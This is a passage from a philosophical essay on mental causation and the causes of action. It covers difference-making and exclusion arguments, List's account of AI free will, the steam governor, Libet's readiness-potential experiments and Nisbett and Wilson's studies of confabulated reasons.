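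List and Menzies turn this requirement into a pair of conditionals. With F for the proposed cause and G for the effect, F makes a difference to G when

F □→ G, and ¬F □→ ¬G.

The two conditions are that G would be present if F were present, and that G would be absent if F were absent. A drug that cures patients at any regular dose of 150 milligrams or more illustrates them. A patient takes exactly 150 milligrams and recovers. "More than 50 milligrams" is too vague to be the cause, because a patient who took 100 would have stayed ill, so the first condition fails. "Exactly 150 milligrams" is too specific, because a patient who took 200 would also have recovered, so the second condition fails. Only "at least 150 milligrams" meets both conditions.

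Both conditionals are true of the monkey's intention, I₁, but one is false of the neural pattern N₁₁, since the monkey would probably have reached anyway without that exact pattern. List and Menzies conclude that the intention caused the reach and the neural pattern did not, even though the pattern was sufficient for it. They call this "downwards exclusion", because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one.

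### When the neural pattern is the cause

The same test can also give the opposite result. Suppose the monkey's nerves work differently, so that its arm moves only when the first neuron fires exactly six times. The intention then does not guarantee a reach, because N₁₂ also realises it but would leave the arm still. The reach depends on N₁₁, or on whatever feature of N₁₁ the nerves respond to. Similarly, if a trainer had taught the pigeon to peck only at crimson, crimson, not red, would cause her to peck. List and Menzies also identify a stranger case, in which the nearest alternatives to N₁₁ would have left the arm still, but the monkey would have reached if it had lacked the intention altogether.

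The intention and the pattern can also both be causes. List and Menzies prove that this happens exactly when three conditions hold. First, the monkey reaches in all the closest situations where the intention is present. Second, it doesn't reach in any of the closest situations where the intention is absent. Third, among the closest situations without N₁₁, it doesn't reach in any where a different pattern realises the intention. They call such a causal relation realisation-sensitive, because a small change in how the brain realises the intention would stop the reach. So on their account the exclusion principle is true of some systems and false of others, and no one can settle it by analysing the word "cause".

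The result depends on whether, in the closest situations without N₁₁, the monkey has a slightly different neural pattern and the same intention, or no intention at all. If the monkey always lacks the intention in those situations, N₁₁ passes the test along with I₁. The rule for reading conditionals that Hall takes from Maudlin, which is to change only what is needed to remove the event, supports List and Menzies here. One spike more or fewer is enough to remove N₁₁, while removing the intention takes a larger change. List and Menzies also argue that people generally expect a causal claim to remain true under small changes in the circumstances. In one of their examples, which comes from David Lewis, he writes a letter that gets someone a job, so another candidate takes a job in a distant city, where she meets the person she marries. One of the couple's descendants eventually dies. Without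 the letter, that descendant would never have lived or died, but it is odd to say that the letter caused the death, since so many small changes would have broken the chain.

The real experiment doesn't show which of these possibilities holds for monkeys. The program was wrong about one reach in three, perhaps because it had data from only some of the relevant neurons, or perhaps because the exact pattern does affect where the arm goes. List and Menzies describe the program as matching the firing patterns with intentions "as revealed in their movements". To test whether a monkey would have made the same reach with the same intention and a different pattern, an experimenter needs to identify the intention without relying on the reach. Otherwise "the intention causes the reach" may become true by definition, which was Reid's criticism of "the strongest motive prevails". List and Menzies accept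 that the question is empirical, but think higher-level causes in the sciences are usually insensitive to how they are realised.

Like simple dependence, their test fails in cases with a backup, such as the colleague who would have asked for the cup if the woman hadn't wanted coffee. List and Menzies deliberately leave such cases out, so they have shown at most that intentions are causes when no backup would have produced the same movement.

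### A free ride on the neurons

Kim thought that a mental property contributes nothing of its own to causing an action. In a passage Baumgartner quotes in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, Kim wrote that a mental property must somehow "ride piggyback on physical causal chains". He saw only one causal process, which runs from one physical state to the next, and asked why it should count as the mental property's own when that property's only significant relation to the physical one is supervenience.

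This is a serious complaint if causation is production, as Kim believed. The table shows that the reach depends on whether the total is ten or more, but only the individual spikes, not their total, send anything down a nerve. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained what production is. If it only means guaranteeing an effect, it isn't causation, because a man's taking contraceptive pills guarantees that he won't get pregnant but makes no difference to whether he does. That is a fair objection to defining production as a guarantee, but the conserved-quantity theory that Kim preferred in his later work requires considerably more. The better reply, from Loewer and Schaffer, is that production of this kind is missing from the basic laws of physics and from the muscle.

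Baumgartner's own objection is harder to answer, because he uses Woodward's definition of causation against the people who rely on it. That definition rules out interventions that are correlated with a cause on a separate route to the effect, and the experimenter must be able to hold such causes fixed. Baumgartner's argument applies to the monkey as follows.

1. The intention causes the reach only if someone could intervene on the intention to see whether the reach changes.
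2. The firing pattern is also a cause of the reach, and its route to the reach does not go through the intention.
3. So an intervention on the intention must leave the firing pattern alone.
4. But the intention supervenes on the pattern, so every change in the intention brings a change in the pattern.
5. So no such intervention is possible, and the intention does not cause the reach.

This argument has weaker premises than Kim's. It requires only that the firing pattern is one of the causes of the reach, not that it is sufficient for it, and it doesn't require overdetermination to be rare. Baumgartner points out that Woodward's theory allows systematic overdetermination. Suppose one neuron sets off two others, and either of those is enough to make a fourth fire. An experimenter can show that each of the middle two is a cause by varying it while holding the other fixed, but no experimenter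 can do this with an intention and the neurons that realise it.

The argument also conflicts with how people find out about each other's reasons. In Baumgartner's example, Shamus believes that speculative investments pay well, and his arm starts to move towards the phone so that he can call his banker. Someone tells him about a credit crunch, and his muscles relax. This looks like an intervention on his belief, but it doesn't meet Woodward's definition because the news also changes his brain, which moves his muscles.

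Woodward wrote in 2008 that a causal claim lacks a clear sense if no coherent intervention could test it. Baumgartner replied that this doesn't help nonreductive physicalists, because the claim that intentions cause movements would then not be false, but it would be either meaningless or outside the scope of Woodward's theory. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), Woodward argued that the exclusion arguments rest on a mistake about what an experimenter should hold fixed. Experimenters control for other causes because one of them might produce a change that they would otherwise attribute to the factor they are studying. The realiser of an intention is not a competing cause of this kind, since nobody can have the intention without some realiser.

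An ordinary example suggests that Woodward is right about this. Suppose we want to know whether a team would have won a match if it had scored three goals. The total supervenes on the goals scored in each half, so it can't change unless the number in at least one half changes. But the total clearly can affect whether the team wins. To test whether it did, we ask what would have happened with a different total, and we let the goals in one half or the other change with it.

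However, the relaxed rule may count too many things as causes. Suppose the monkey's firing pattern realises both the intention and a feeling of being about to reach, and that this feeling has no effect on anything. Any change to the feeling would still change the pattern, and some of these changes would stop the reach. The rule could then count the feeling as a cause, and no experiment could show that it was idle. Woodward can reply that if two theories predict the same result for every possible intervention, there is no clear difference between them. Those who think idle and active properties really differ, as Kim clearly did, will not accept this.

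Another version of the objection uses causal Bayes nets, which are diagrams of arrows between variables with a probability for each combination of values. *Causal exclusion without physical completeness and no overdetermination* uses them to argue for exclusion without the second and fourth premises. This matters because, as *Anti-reductionist Interventionism* (2023) explains, Woodward's theory depends on such nets. Part of the idea is that if we already know the monkey's exact firing pattern, learning its intention tells us nothing more about whether it will reach. But in the table, if we already know that the monkey has the intention, we know that it will reach, and learning the exact pattern adds nothing. So in a case like this, testing which one adds information gives no reason to prefer the neurons.

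Philosophers who apply Woodward's theory to this question don't all agree on the details. Woodward's own treatment, in *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument* (2014), differs in some respects from List and Menzies's. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, thinks that all three were right to turn to interventions but were sidetracked by questions about multiple realisation. He has a point, since Woodward's reply to Baumgartner would work just as well if every intention had only one possible realiser. Multiple realisation does matter, though, for the further claim that the intention is a cause and the exact neural pattern is not.

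### If the intention is the firing

An identity theorist can avoid these problems by giving up the first premise. If the intention is the neural activity, the two can't compete as causes, and nobody has to intervene on one while leaving the other alone. But it is hard to say which neural activity the intention is. It can't be N₁₁, because the monkey has the same intention when N₁₂ occurs.

Kim, Lewis and others answered Putnam by dividing mental properties up. On their view, there is no single property of being in pain, only pain-for-humans, pain-for-octopuses and so on, each identical with a different physical property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that this means giving up the idea that pain is a single natural kind. People and octopuses in pain would share only a resemblance and a name. The problem is worse in the monkey's case. Its firing patterns differ from one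 reach to the next, so if we divided its intention in the same way, it would hardly ever have the same intention twice.

A better candidate is the total number of firings, which in the table is at least ten for N₁₁, N₁₂ and N₁₃ but not for the other pattern. This total is a property of neurons, and a physiologist can measure it. If the intention is identical with firing ten times or more, it is physical, it causes the reach by List and Menzies's test, and it stays the same when the details change. This identity might hold for only one species, or even one animal, so it doesn't answer Putnam's point about sharks. It does suggest that the choice in this case is more between a coarse and a fine description of the same brain than between mind and matter.

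The exclusion argument still applies even then, because someone could ask whether the total causes anything that the exact pattern doesn't already cause. The same question arises for many properties outside psychology. An earthquake's magnitude is a coarse property too, and the exact motions of the rock are enough to bring down a house. Some philosophers take this as a reason to stop worrying about the argument, because it would be very odd if no earthquake's magnitude ever mattered. Others conclude that we should be more careful about which effects we attribute to magnitudes.

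Another kind of identity theorist distinguishes a type of property from a particular instance of it, which philosophers call a trope. The redness of one apple and the redness of another are two tropes of the same type. On this view, the monkey's intention on this occasion is the same trope as its neural state on this occasion, even though the types are different, so there is only one cause. Critics reply that the problem recurs, since we can still ask whether the trope moves the arm because it is an intention or because it is a neural state. Defenders of the view say that a trope doesn't have separate aspects, one of which could move the arm while the other didn't.

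### A program and the machine that runs it

Computer programs are designed to be multiply realisable. The same route planner can run on different chips, and the voltages inside a single chip vary slightly from one run to the next. Suppose a delivery robot has stored the information that a bridge is closed, and it takes the longer road. If the voltages had been slightly different, it would still have taken that road, because engineers build the hardware to work despite small variations. If it had stored the information that the bridge was open, it would have crossed. By List and Menzies's test, what the robot represents about the bridge caused it to take the longer road, and the exact pattern of voltages didn't.

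In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) applies this test to artificial intelligence. He proposes that anything has free will if it meets three conditions.

- It is an intentional agent, which acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- It has more than one course of action to choose from.
- It has causal control, meaning that those beliefs and desires are the difference-making causes of what it does.

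A person has causal control over raising his arm in a committee if he wouldn't raise it without intending to vote yes, and would still raise it with that intention in similar circumstances. The exact state of his brain is too detailed to meet both conditions. For a machine, List asks whether its representations and goals sometimes explain what it does better than low-level states, such as steps of the algorithm. If so, the machine has causal control. List adds that free will would belong to the whole system, not to the computer as a physical device, just as it belongs to a person and not to the person's brain.

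List doesn't claim that any current system has free will, and his third condition is fairly easy to meet by itself. A thermostat's reading makes a difference to whether the heating comes on, so the first condition is mainly what excludes thermostats. It is also easier to say what the robot represents than what a neural network represents. Engineers decided how the robot would store information about bridges, but nobody decided this for a network that learned from data, so researchers have to intervene on its internal states to find out which of them matter.

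Supporters of integrated information theory reach nearly the opposite conclusion about computers. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed it as a theory of consciousness, and Christof Koch is one of its best-known defenders. To apply the theory, researchers work out what would happen if they set the units of a physical system to each of their possible states. They then calculate how far the whole system constrains its own past and future beyond what its parts do separately. Where two sets of units overlap, only the set with the higher value counts as an entity with causal power of its own. This is also an exclusion principle, but it selects a set by calculation instead of always favouring the lower level.

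In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Graham Findlay, Koch, Tononi and colleagues compared a small network of logic units with a simple computer that simulates it perfectly. By the theory's calculation, the network forms a single whole, while the computer breaks into small fragments that don't correspond to anything in the program. On this view, causal power in a conventional computer belongs to pieces of hardware, and a program has none of its own. The theory's supporters allow that a machine with different wiring could form a single whole.

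In *Only What Exists Can Cause* (2022), Tononi, Koch and others argue that we, and not our neurons or atoms, are the true causes of our willed actions. They can say this because their integrated information theory allows a coarse description of a system to have more causal power than a detailed one. In 2013, Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi had used a simpler measure of causal power to argue that "macro can beat micro". For example, suppose a system has four states. From any of the first three, it moves at random to one of those three, and from the fourth it always stays where it is. If we set it to each of the four states equally often, knowing where it started gives 0.81 bits of information, on average, about where it goes next. Now group the first three states together as A and call the fourth B. If we set the system to A and B equally often, knowing where it started gives one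 bit.

As in Yablo's pigeon example, the coarse description leaves out detail that makes no difference. But the gain comes from how often we set the system to its fourth state, which is a quarter of the time in the four-state description and half the time in the coarse one. If we set the four-state system to its fourth state half the time, it also gives one bit. So it isn't clear whether the coarse level has more causal power or we have only chosen a different set of interventions. The theory as a whole is also controversial, and in 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling it pseudoscience.

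Even if the theory is right, it doesn't refute List's conditionals. List asks what makes a difference to a system's actions, while Tononi and Koch ask how much a system affects itself. Since the network and the computer behave alike, on List's account they could give the same output for the same reason despite their different wiring. To refute the conditionals, Tononi and Koch need a further principle, that only something with causal power over itself can truly cause anything else. This principle would rule out much more than programs. A billiard ball is probably not an integrated whole in the theory's sense, and if it isn't, it couldn't truly cause another ball to move.

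## The steam governor and the spontaneous finger movement: action without a single starting event

Both sides in the dispute over the monkey's reach assumed that something happens in its brain before its arm moves. They disagreed about whether the earlier event that mattered was an intention or a firing pattern. But a person who reaches for a cup also watches it, and what she sees keeps altering where her hand goes. In 1986 Melvyn Goodale, Denis Pélisson and Claude Prablanc asked people to point at a light. On some trials, the researchers moved the light while the person's eyes were jumping towards it. The participants didn't notice the change, yet their hands went to the new position without any extra delay. They had decided to point before the light moved, and they corrected their aim without making a new decision.

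The philosopher Tim van Gelder suggested in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995) that in much of thought and behaviour, inner states and the outside world might continuously change each other. His model was the governor, a device that James Watt fitted to steam engines.

### An engine that regulates itself

A steam engine that drives looms has to turn at a steady rate, but connecting another loom slows it down and a hotter fire speeds it up. Watt solved this problem with the centrifugal governor, which he adapted from windmills. A vertical spindle turns at a rate proportional to the engine's speed. Two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends hang from the spindle and swing outward as it turns faster, and a linkage connects them to the valve that lets in the steam. If the engine speeds up, the arms rise and partly close the valve, so less steam comes in and the engine slows.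 If the engine slows down, the arms fall and the valve opens. The engine's speed and the angle of the arms affect each other continuously and at the same time.

Van Gelder describes the arms with an equation for a pendulum that hangs from a rotating hinge:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt.

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, ω is the engine's speed, and the left-hand side is the acceleration of the angle. The first term on the right is the outward effect of the spinning, where n depends on the gearing between engine and spindle. The second is gravity pulling the arms back down, where g is the strength of gravity and l is the length of the arms. The third is friction at the hinges, which grows with how fast the arms rise or fall. Without friction, the arms would keep swinging back and forth past the correct angle.

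When the arms are steady, the friction term is zero and the first two terms cancel out. Unless the arms are hanging straight down, this means that

cos θ = g / (l n² ω²).

Suppose the arms are half a metre long and the spindle turns at the same rate as the engine. At 50 turns a minute the arms settle at about 44 degrees, and at 60 turns a minute they settle at about 60 degrees. The equation treats the engine's speed as given, so it describes only half of the loop. A second equation has to describe how the speed changes with the valve's setting, which depends on θ.

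Van Gelder contrasts this with a governor that solves the same problem by computation.

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they match, return to step 1. If they don't, measure the steam pressure, then calculate how much it should change and how far to move the valve.
4. Adjust the valve and return to step 1.

In this version, every movement of the valve follows a measurement, a comparison and a calculation. If we replace the measurement with a belief and the desired speed with a desire, we get roughly the contact model's picture of an action. Watt's governor has no such steps. Van Gelder concluded that it doesn't compute anything or contain any representations, and that cognition may be more like it than like the computational governor. He didn't claim that the governor itself thinks.

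### Whether the arms represent the speed

Van Gelder thought that the idea of representation was too simple for the relation between the arms and the engine, which are "at all times both determined by, and determining, each other's behavior". Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replies that one thing can stand in for another even when each is continuously changing the other. He divides the machine into three parts that work on different principles. Steam pressure drives the flywheel, centrifugal force raises the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. The flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to encode the speed in a form that the valve could use. For Bechtel, a representation carries information, or has the function of carrying it, for a part of the system that uses that information, as the valve does.

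Van Gelder also objected that the arm angle lags behind the speed except when the engine is running steadily, so the two aren't properly correlated. Bechtel answers that a representation can be late or wrong. He borrows an argument from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who held that something is a representation because of how a system uses it. An alarm built to detect radiation leaks would still represent leaks even if no leak had ever occurred and it had only given false alarms.

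This is a generous definition of representation, and Bechtel grants that the arm angle is a very low-level example, far from the concepts people use in planning. But his argument shows that something can have content while it is part of a continuous loop. It doesn't give the contact model a starting event, because the angle represents the speed the whole time the engine is running. There is no moment when the representation first occurs and then acts on the valve.

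### Two index fingers

Scott Kelso found a similar pattern in human movement. Hold up both index fingers and wag them in parallel, like windscreen wipers, so that both go left and then both go right. If you speed up, at some point your fingers will switch to a mirror-image pattern, in which they move towards each other and then apart, even though you didn't mean to switch. In 1985 Hermann Haken, Kelso and Herbert Bunz modelled this with one equation for φ, the difference in phase between the two fingers:

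dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ.

φ is zero in the mirror-image pattern and π, or half a cycle, in the parallel one. Both a and b are positive, and the ratio b/a falls as the fingers move faster. Near the parallel pattern, a small deviation changes at the rate a − 4b for each unit of deviation. So deviations die away while b is more than a quarter of a, and they grow once it is less. In the mirror-image pattern they always die away. Fingers that are moving in parallel therefore become unstable at a certain pace, and the next small disturbance carries them into the other pattern.

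Nothing we could call a decision to switch happens before the switch. The pace rises gradually, and the disturbance that finally upsets the parallel pattern would have made no difference a few seconds earlier. People can also switch patterns on purpose. Gregor Schöner and Kelso modelled this by adding to the equation a term that draws φ towards the intended pattern. Such an intention may begin at a definite time, for instance when an experimenter tells someone to switch, but it affects the movement for as long as it lasts.

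### Intentions as constraints

Alicia Juarrero built a theory of action on ideas like these in *Dynamics in Action* (1999), which starts by asking how a wink differs from a blink. She thinks philosophers who call intentions causes have inherited a narrow idea of efficient causation from early modern science, in which one thing pushes another and then stops affecting it, as when a cue ball strikes a red ball. An intention has to keep shaping a movement until the movement is complete, and Juarrero believes causal theories have trouble with cases like the climber because they treat the intention as only a trigger. This is close to Frankfurt's view of guidance, but she adds an account of how an intention guides.

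In her account, an intention acts as a constraint, meaning it changes how likely various outcomes are. She takes the idea from information theory and distinguishes two kinds of constraint. A context-free constraint makes some outcomes more common than others in general, as "e" is more common than "q" in English. A context-sensitive constraint makes one outcome depend on another. After a "q", the next letter is almost certain to be "u", although the "q" doesn't push the "u" onto the page.

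In some systems, the parts create constraints on themselves. Gentle heat from below at first passes through a thin layer of liquid without causing any overall flow. Above a certain temperature difference between bottom and top, the liquid starts to circulate in regular cells. The moving molecules make up each cell, and the cell's flow limits where any one of them is likely to go. Juarrero thinks that forming an intention reorganises brain activity in a similar way, making some movements likely and others very unlikely, while leaving the details to depend on what happens along the way. The woman who wants coffee doesn't need to have planned the path of each finger.

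However, a constraint can work by pushing. A bead on a curved wire can go only where the wire goes, because the wire presses on it sideways at each bend. If the wire is fixed and has no friction, this pressure changes the bead's momentum without giving it any energy. So a constraint need not supply the energy for a movement, but the example doesn't show that a constraint can work without contact. The connection between "q" and "u" is a fact about probabilities instead, and it holds only because writers know how to spell. If an intention constrains the brain, something must also make that constraint hold, and the obvious candidate is neurons exciting and inhibiting their neighbours.

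### Cutting the loop into steps

A defender of the contact model can take this further and argue that a loop is only a series of ordinary causes that we have described too coarsely. Each molecule in the heated liquid collides with its neighbours, and the cell doesn't do anything in addition. The same goes for the governor if we divide time finely enough. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, builds a causal model of the governor that works like this. He adds an equation for the engine,

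J dω/dt = P₁ − P,

where J is its resistance to changes in rotation, P₁ is the turning force from the steam, and P is the opposing force from the workload. At each step, the current speed and angle determine how the arms accelerate. This acceleration changes their velocity at the next step, and the velocity then changes their angle. The angle sets the valve, the valve sets the turning force from the steam, and this changes the engine's speed. So speed now affects speed later, and nothing has to cause itself.

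Dividing the loop into steps seems to be a good answer to anyone who thinks that loops require a new kind of causation. But the modeller chooses the length of the steps, since time in the original equations is continuous. Also, none of the steps starts the process. Connecting another loom sets off an adjustment, but it doesn't explain why the engine settles down again instead of stopping. The explanation has to include how the arms, the valve and the engine are connected, and they were connected that way long before anyone added the loom.

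Weinberger also shows that the order of causes depends on how long we watch. In the short run, the speed determines the angle of the arms. Over a longer period, the force from the steam has to match the workload, or the engine would keep speeding up or slowing down. That force requires a particular valve opening, and therefore a particular arm angle. The equation for steady arms shows that they can hold this angle at only one speed. So in the long run, the workload determines the force from the steam, which determines both the angle and the speed.

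The governor doesn't hold the speed constant, although textbooks and van Gelder say that it does. When another loom is added, the engine needs more steam, so the arms must hang lower, and they do so only if the engine turns a little more slowly. If the speed stayed the same, the arms could never let in a different amount of steam. In Weinberger's view, the governor matches the supply of steam to the demand, and that is hard to see from the individual steps.

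This makes it harder to test what causes what by intervening. If an engineer forced the engine to turn at a fixed speed, the arms would stay at one angle and the steam would no longer respond to the workload. She might conclude that the workload has no effect on the steam, when she had broken the mechanism through which the workload affects it. Weinberger argues that some causal relationships hold only while nobody intervenes on certain variables. Someone studying a reach could make the same kind of mistake by holding the hand still to see what the intention does without feedback.

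### Libet's clock

The governor always responds to something outside it, so a movement that someone makes for no particular reason, at a moment of her own choosing, might seem a better place to look for a starting event. In 1983 Benjamin Libet and his colleagues published an experiment on movements like this. Participants watched a spot of light go round a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. They flexed a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it, and afterwards said where the spot had been when they first became aware of the urge to move.

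Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke had discovered in the 1960s. Other brain activity makes it hard to see in a single trial, so Libet's team lined up about 40 trials by the moment the muscle became active and averaged the recordings before that moment.

| Event | Average time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
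| Readiness potential begins, in trials with some planning | about 1,000 milliseconds |
| Readiness potential begins, in trials without planning | about 550 milliseconds |
| Participant reports first feeling the urge to move | about 200 milliseconds |

To check how accurately people could time events with the clock, the team also gave them weak pulses on the skin at random times. People reported the pulses about 50 milliseconds too early, so the urge may have come about 150 milliseconds before the movement. With or without this correction, the readiness potential began at least a third of a second before the urge. Libet concluded that the brain starts a voluntary act unconsciously, and that conscious will can only stop the act in the short time that remains.

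This conclusion threatens the conscious will, but it keeps the contact model's first requirement, that some event starts the act, even if the person isn't aware of it. To reach this conclusion, Libet had to assume that the readiness potential begins when the brain decides to move. Mele argued that the potential might instead be an urge, or preparation for a later decision.

The reported times are also open to doubt. In 2009 William Banks and Eve Isham played a beep between 5 and 60 milliseconds after people pressed a button, and told them that it marked the press. The later the beep came, the later people said they had decided. A beep after the movement can't have changed when they decided, so people seem to work out the time of a decision partly from what happens afterwards.

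Andersen (2009) argues in *The Causal Structure of Conscious Agency* that Libet's result about the lateness of volition holds only if the volition participants were supposed to be timing is a short, separate act, like flexing a mental muscle to make neurons fire. She points to three other ways in which awareness affects action. People have conscious goals, they are aware of things around them that are relevant to those goals, and they can be conscious of carrying out the action. Her evidence comes from research on automatic behaviour, which shows what people do differently when one of these is missing. Libet's participants had consciously agreed to move a hand from time to time, and they did so until the experiment was over. The timing of the urge does not show that this agreement had no effect.

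### A starting event that may come from averaging

Libet's team averaged only recordings that ended in a movement, which makes the average misleading. Suppose we averaged a share's price over the weeks before each of its peaks. The average would rise smoothly towards the peak even if every change in the price had been random, so it would be a mistake to look for an event that started the rise.

In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that the readiness potential arises in a similar way. In their model, activity in the brain's motor system builds up, leaks away and fluctuates at random, and the person moves when it reaches a threshold. In each short interval Δt, the activity x changes by

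Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt.

The steady input, I, comes from the instruction to move at some point. The leak, kx, grows with the level of activity. At each step the model draws a new random number, ξ, from a bell curve centred on zero, and c sets the size of the fluctuations.

The values I = 0.11, k = 0.5 and c = 0.1 per second, with a threshold of 0.3, are close to those that fitted how long participants waited before moving. Without noise, x would rise to I/k, or 0.22, where the input and the leak balance, and stay there, so the person would never move. With noise, x wanders around 0.22 with a standard deviation of c/√(2k), or 0.1, so sooner or later it reaches 0.3. Just below the threshold, the leak is larger than the input, so the steady part of the equation pulls x back down, and only a run of upward fluctuations can carry it across.

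If we line up many such crossings and average the activity before them, we get a slow rise that looks much like the readiness potential. No trial has to contain a decision at the point where the average begins to rise. In this model, the threshold crossing is the nearest thing to a decision to move now. It comes shortly before the movement, close to when people report the urge.

Schurger and his colleagues tested this by interrupting people with a click at random times while they were waiting to move, and asking them to respond to the click as fast as they could. If activity was near the threshold when the click came, the response should be quick. The voltage before the fastest responses did drift in the same direction as the readiness potential, even though nobody could have known a click was coming. This supports the idea that slow fluctuations affect when people move, but it doesn't show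 that they account for the whole readiness potential.

Later results are mixed. In 2020 Eoin Travers, Patrick Haggard and colleagues searched recordings for events resembling the readiness potential at times when nobody was about to move. They found many, but these were no more common in trials where people were free to move than in trials where they weren't. Events with the right shape over time tended to have the wrong pattern across the scalp, and the same search found similar events in artificial noise. The team concluded that these were false matches and that the readiness potential may be specific to voluntary action. A defender of the accumulator model could reply that the relevant fluctuations are too small to pick out in single trials, but the model would then be harder to test.

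In 2011 Itzhak Fried, Roy Mukamel and Gabriel Kreiman recorded from single neurons in patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. From 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, a region involved in planning movements, they could predict with over 80% accuracy that a decision was coming, 700 milliseconds before the patients reported making one. The accumulator model also implies that earlier activity should be informative, because someone whose activity is already high is more likely to move soon, so the result doesn't show that the patients had already decided.

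In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested whether people can still cancel a movement after the readiness potential has begun. They trained a computer to detect the potential while people prepared to press a pedal, and to show a stop signal when it did. People could cancel the movement if the signal came more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement was due to begin. So even if the early part of the readiness potential is preparation and not noise, it doesn't commit anyone to moving.

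### A thousand dollars for charity

In all of these experiments, people had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. In 2019 Uri Maoz, Gideon Yaffe, Christof Koch and Liad Mudrik compared arbitrary choices like these with choices that mattered. Participants first rated non-profit organisations, then chose between pairs of them by pressing a key with the left or right hand. In the deliberate condition, the choice could lead to a $1,000 donation to the organisation they preferred. In the arbitrary condition, both organisations would receive $500 whichever key the participant pressed.

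The researchers found the usual readiness potential before arbitrary choices, but it was largely absent before deliberate ones. A later signal, which shows which hand is about to move, was similar in both conditions, so the deliberate presses needed preparation too. In their model, random fluctuations drive arbitrary choices, while a separate process based on differences in value drives deliberate ones. If this is right, Libet's findings may not apply to decisions about what job to take or whom to marry.

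The result has limits. People took longer over deliberate choices, and the brain activity involved in weighing two charities could hide a small, slow change in voltage, although the researchers ran further analyses to address such concerns. The participants also chose which key to press, whereas Libet's chose when to move. The absence of a readiness potential is evidence against one proposed precursor of the decision, but it reveals little about what does come before it.

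On the contact model, one earlier mental event should explain both why a participant moved her hand and why she moved it when she did. If Schurger's model is correct, the arbitrary movements have no such single cause. The crossing of a threshold comes just before the movement and explains its timing, but the fluctuations that produce the crossing aren't about anything, and they wouldn't have produced a movement in someone who hadn't agreed to take part. The participant's agreement is about moving her hand, and she wouldn't have moved without it, but it was in place for the whole session, so it can't explain the timing.

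Leibniz thought that impressions too slight to notice must determine which of two identical cups a person picks. Random fluctuations could also determine the choice, and unlike his impressions they can be tested for, but they aren't motives. Broad asked defenders of agent causation how a cause without a date could explain when an action happens. Here, an event with a date explains when the person moved, and it doesn't have to be her reason for moving then, because she had none.

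The deliberate choices give more support to the idea of a prior mental event, since a participant might read the two names, judge that one charity is better, and press the key because of that judgment. But she had rated the charities earlier, and may have cared about one of them for years. As with Di Nucci's bottle on the desk, the only mental event on that trial may have been noticing a name, and she already had the preference that made her choose it.

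## Swapped photographs and hidden hints: whether stated reasons reveal what caused a choice

If asked why she pressed the left-hand key, a participant in the charity experiment might have said that the charity on the left does more for children. Most listeners would believe her because her answer makes sense of what she did, but that doesn't show it is true. Larry's wish for cream soda also made sense of his trip to the barber, and on Davidson's view it was his reason only if it caused him to go. To test whether such explanations are true, psychologists have secretly changed something that affects people's choices and then asked them why they chose as they did.

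### The pair on the right

In a test run as a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson (1977, *Telling More Than We Can Know*) laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. The researchers guessed that people were holding off on the first pairs they saw in favour of later ones.

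In another of their studies, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs, some of which were cues for later questions. For example, the researchers expected students who had learned "ocean-moon" to be more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. On average, the eight cues doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

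Some of them may have been right, because if 10% of students say "Tide" without a cue and 20% say it with one, about half of the cued students who said it would have said it anyway. When the researchers asked directly about the cues, a third of the students agreed that the words had probably influenced them. But for some answers nobody said they were influenced, and for others far more students said so than the cue could have affected.

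People also cited influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, yet 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the passage's emotional impact. Students who hadn't read the description predicted that it would have affected them in almost the same way.

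This last result is the best evidence for Nisbett and Wilson's explanation. If people could observe what moved them, those who had read the description should have known something that the others could only guess. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were guessing. In their view, people explain a choice by judging whether a given factor would plausibly lead to it, and they get it right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. So a woman who says she reached for a cup because she wanted coffee is probably right, but on this theory a stranger watching her could have said the same on the same grounds.

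Nisbett and Wilson said they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. We therefore can't use their error rates to estimate how often people are wrong in ordinary life, just as we can't use a book of visual illusions to estimate how often people misjudge the length of a line. They also said that their attempt to select for errors had mostly failed, since they were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect. That makes the studies fairer, but it also suggests that these influences were unusually hard for anyone to guess.

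They also admitted that the factors they varied may have been necessary for some choices without being sufficient, so participants may have been right that something else mattered more. The effect of position shows up only when many people's choices are compared. Each shopper saw one arrangement and made one choice, and she could not have known from observing herself what she would have chosen if the stockings had been in a different order.

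*Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 reply to the stockings study, argues that sceptics have confused a decision process, which introspection is supposed to tell us about, with its causes. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the pairs and that the last one seemed smoothest, even if she had no idea that its position made it seem so. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it leaves her unable to tell by introspection what caused her choice.

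### Defending a photograph nobody chose

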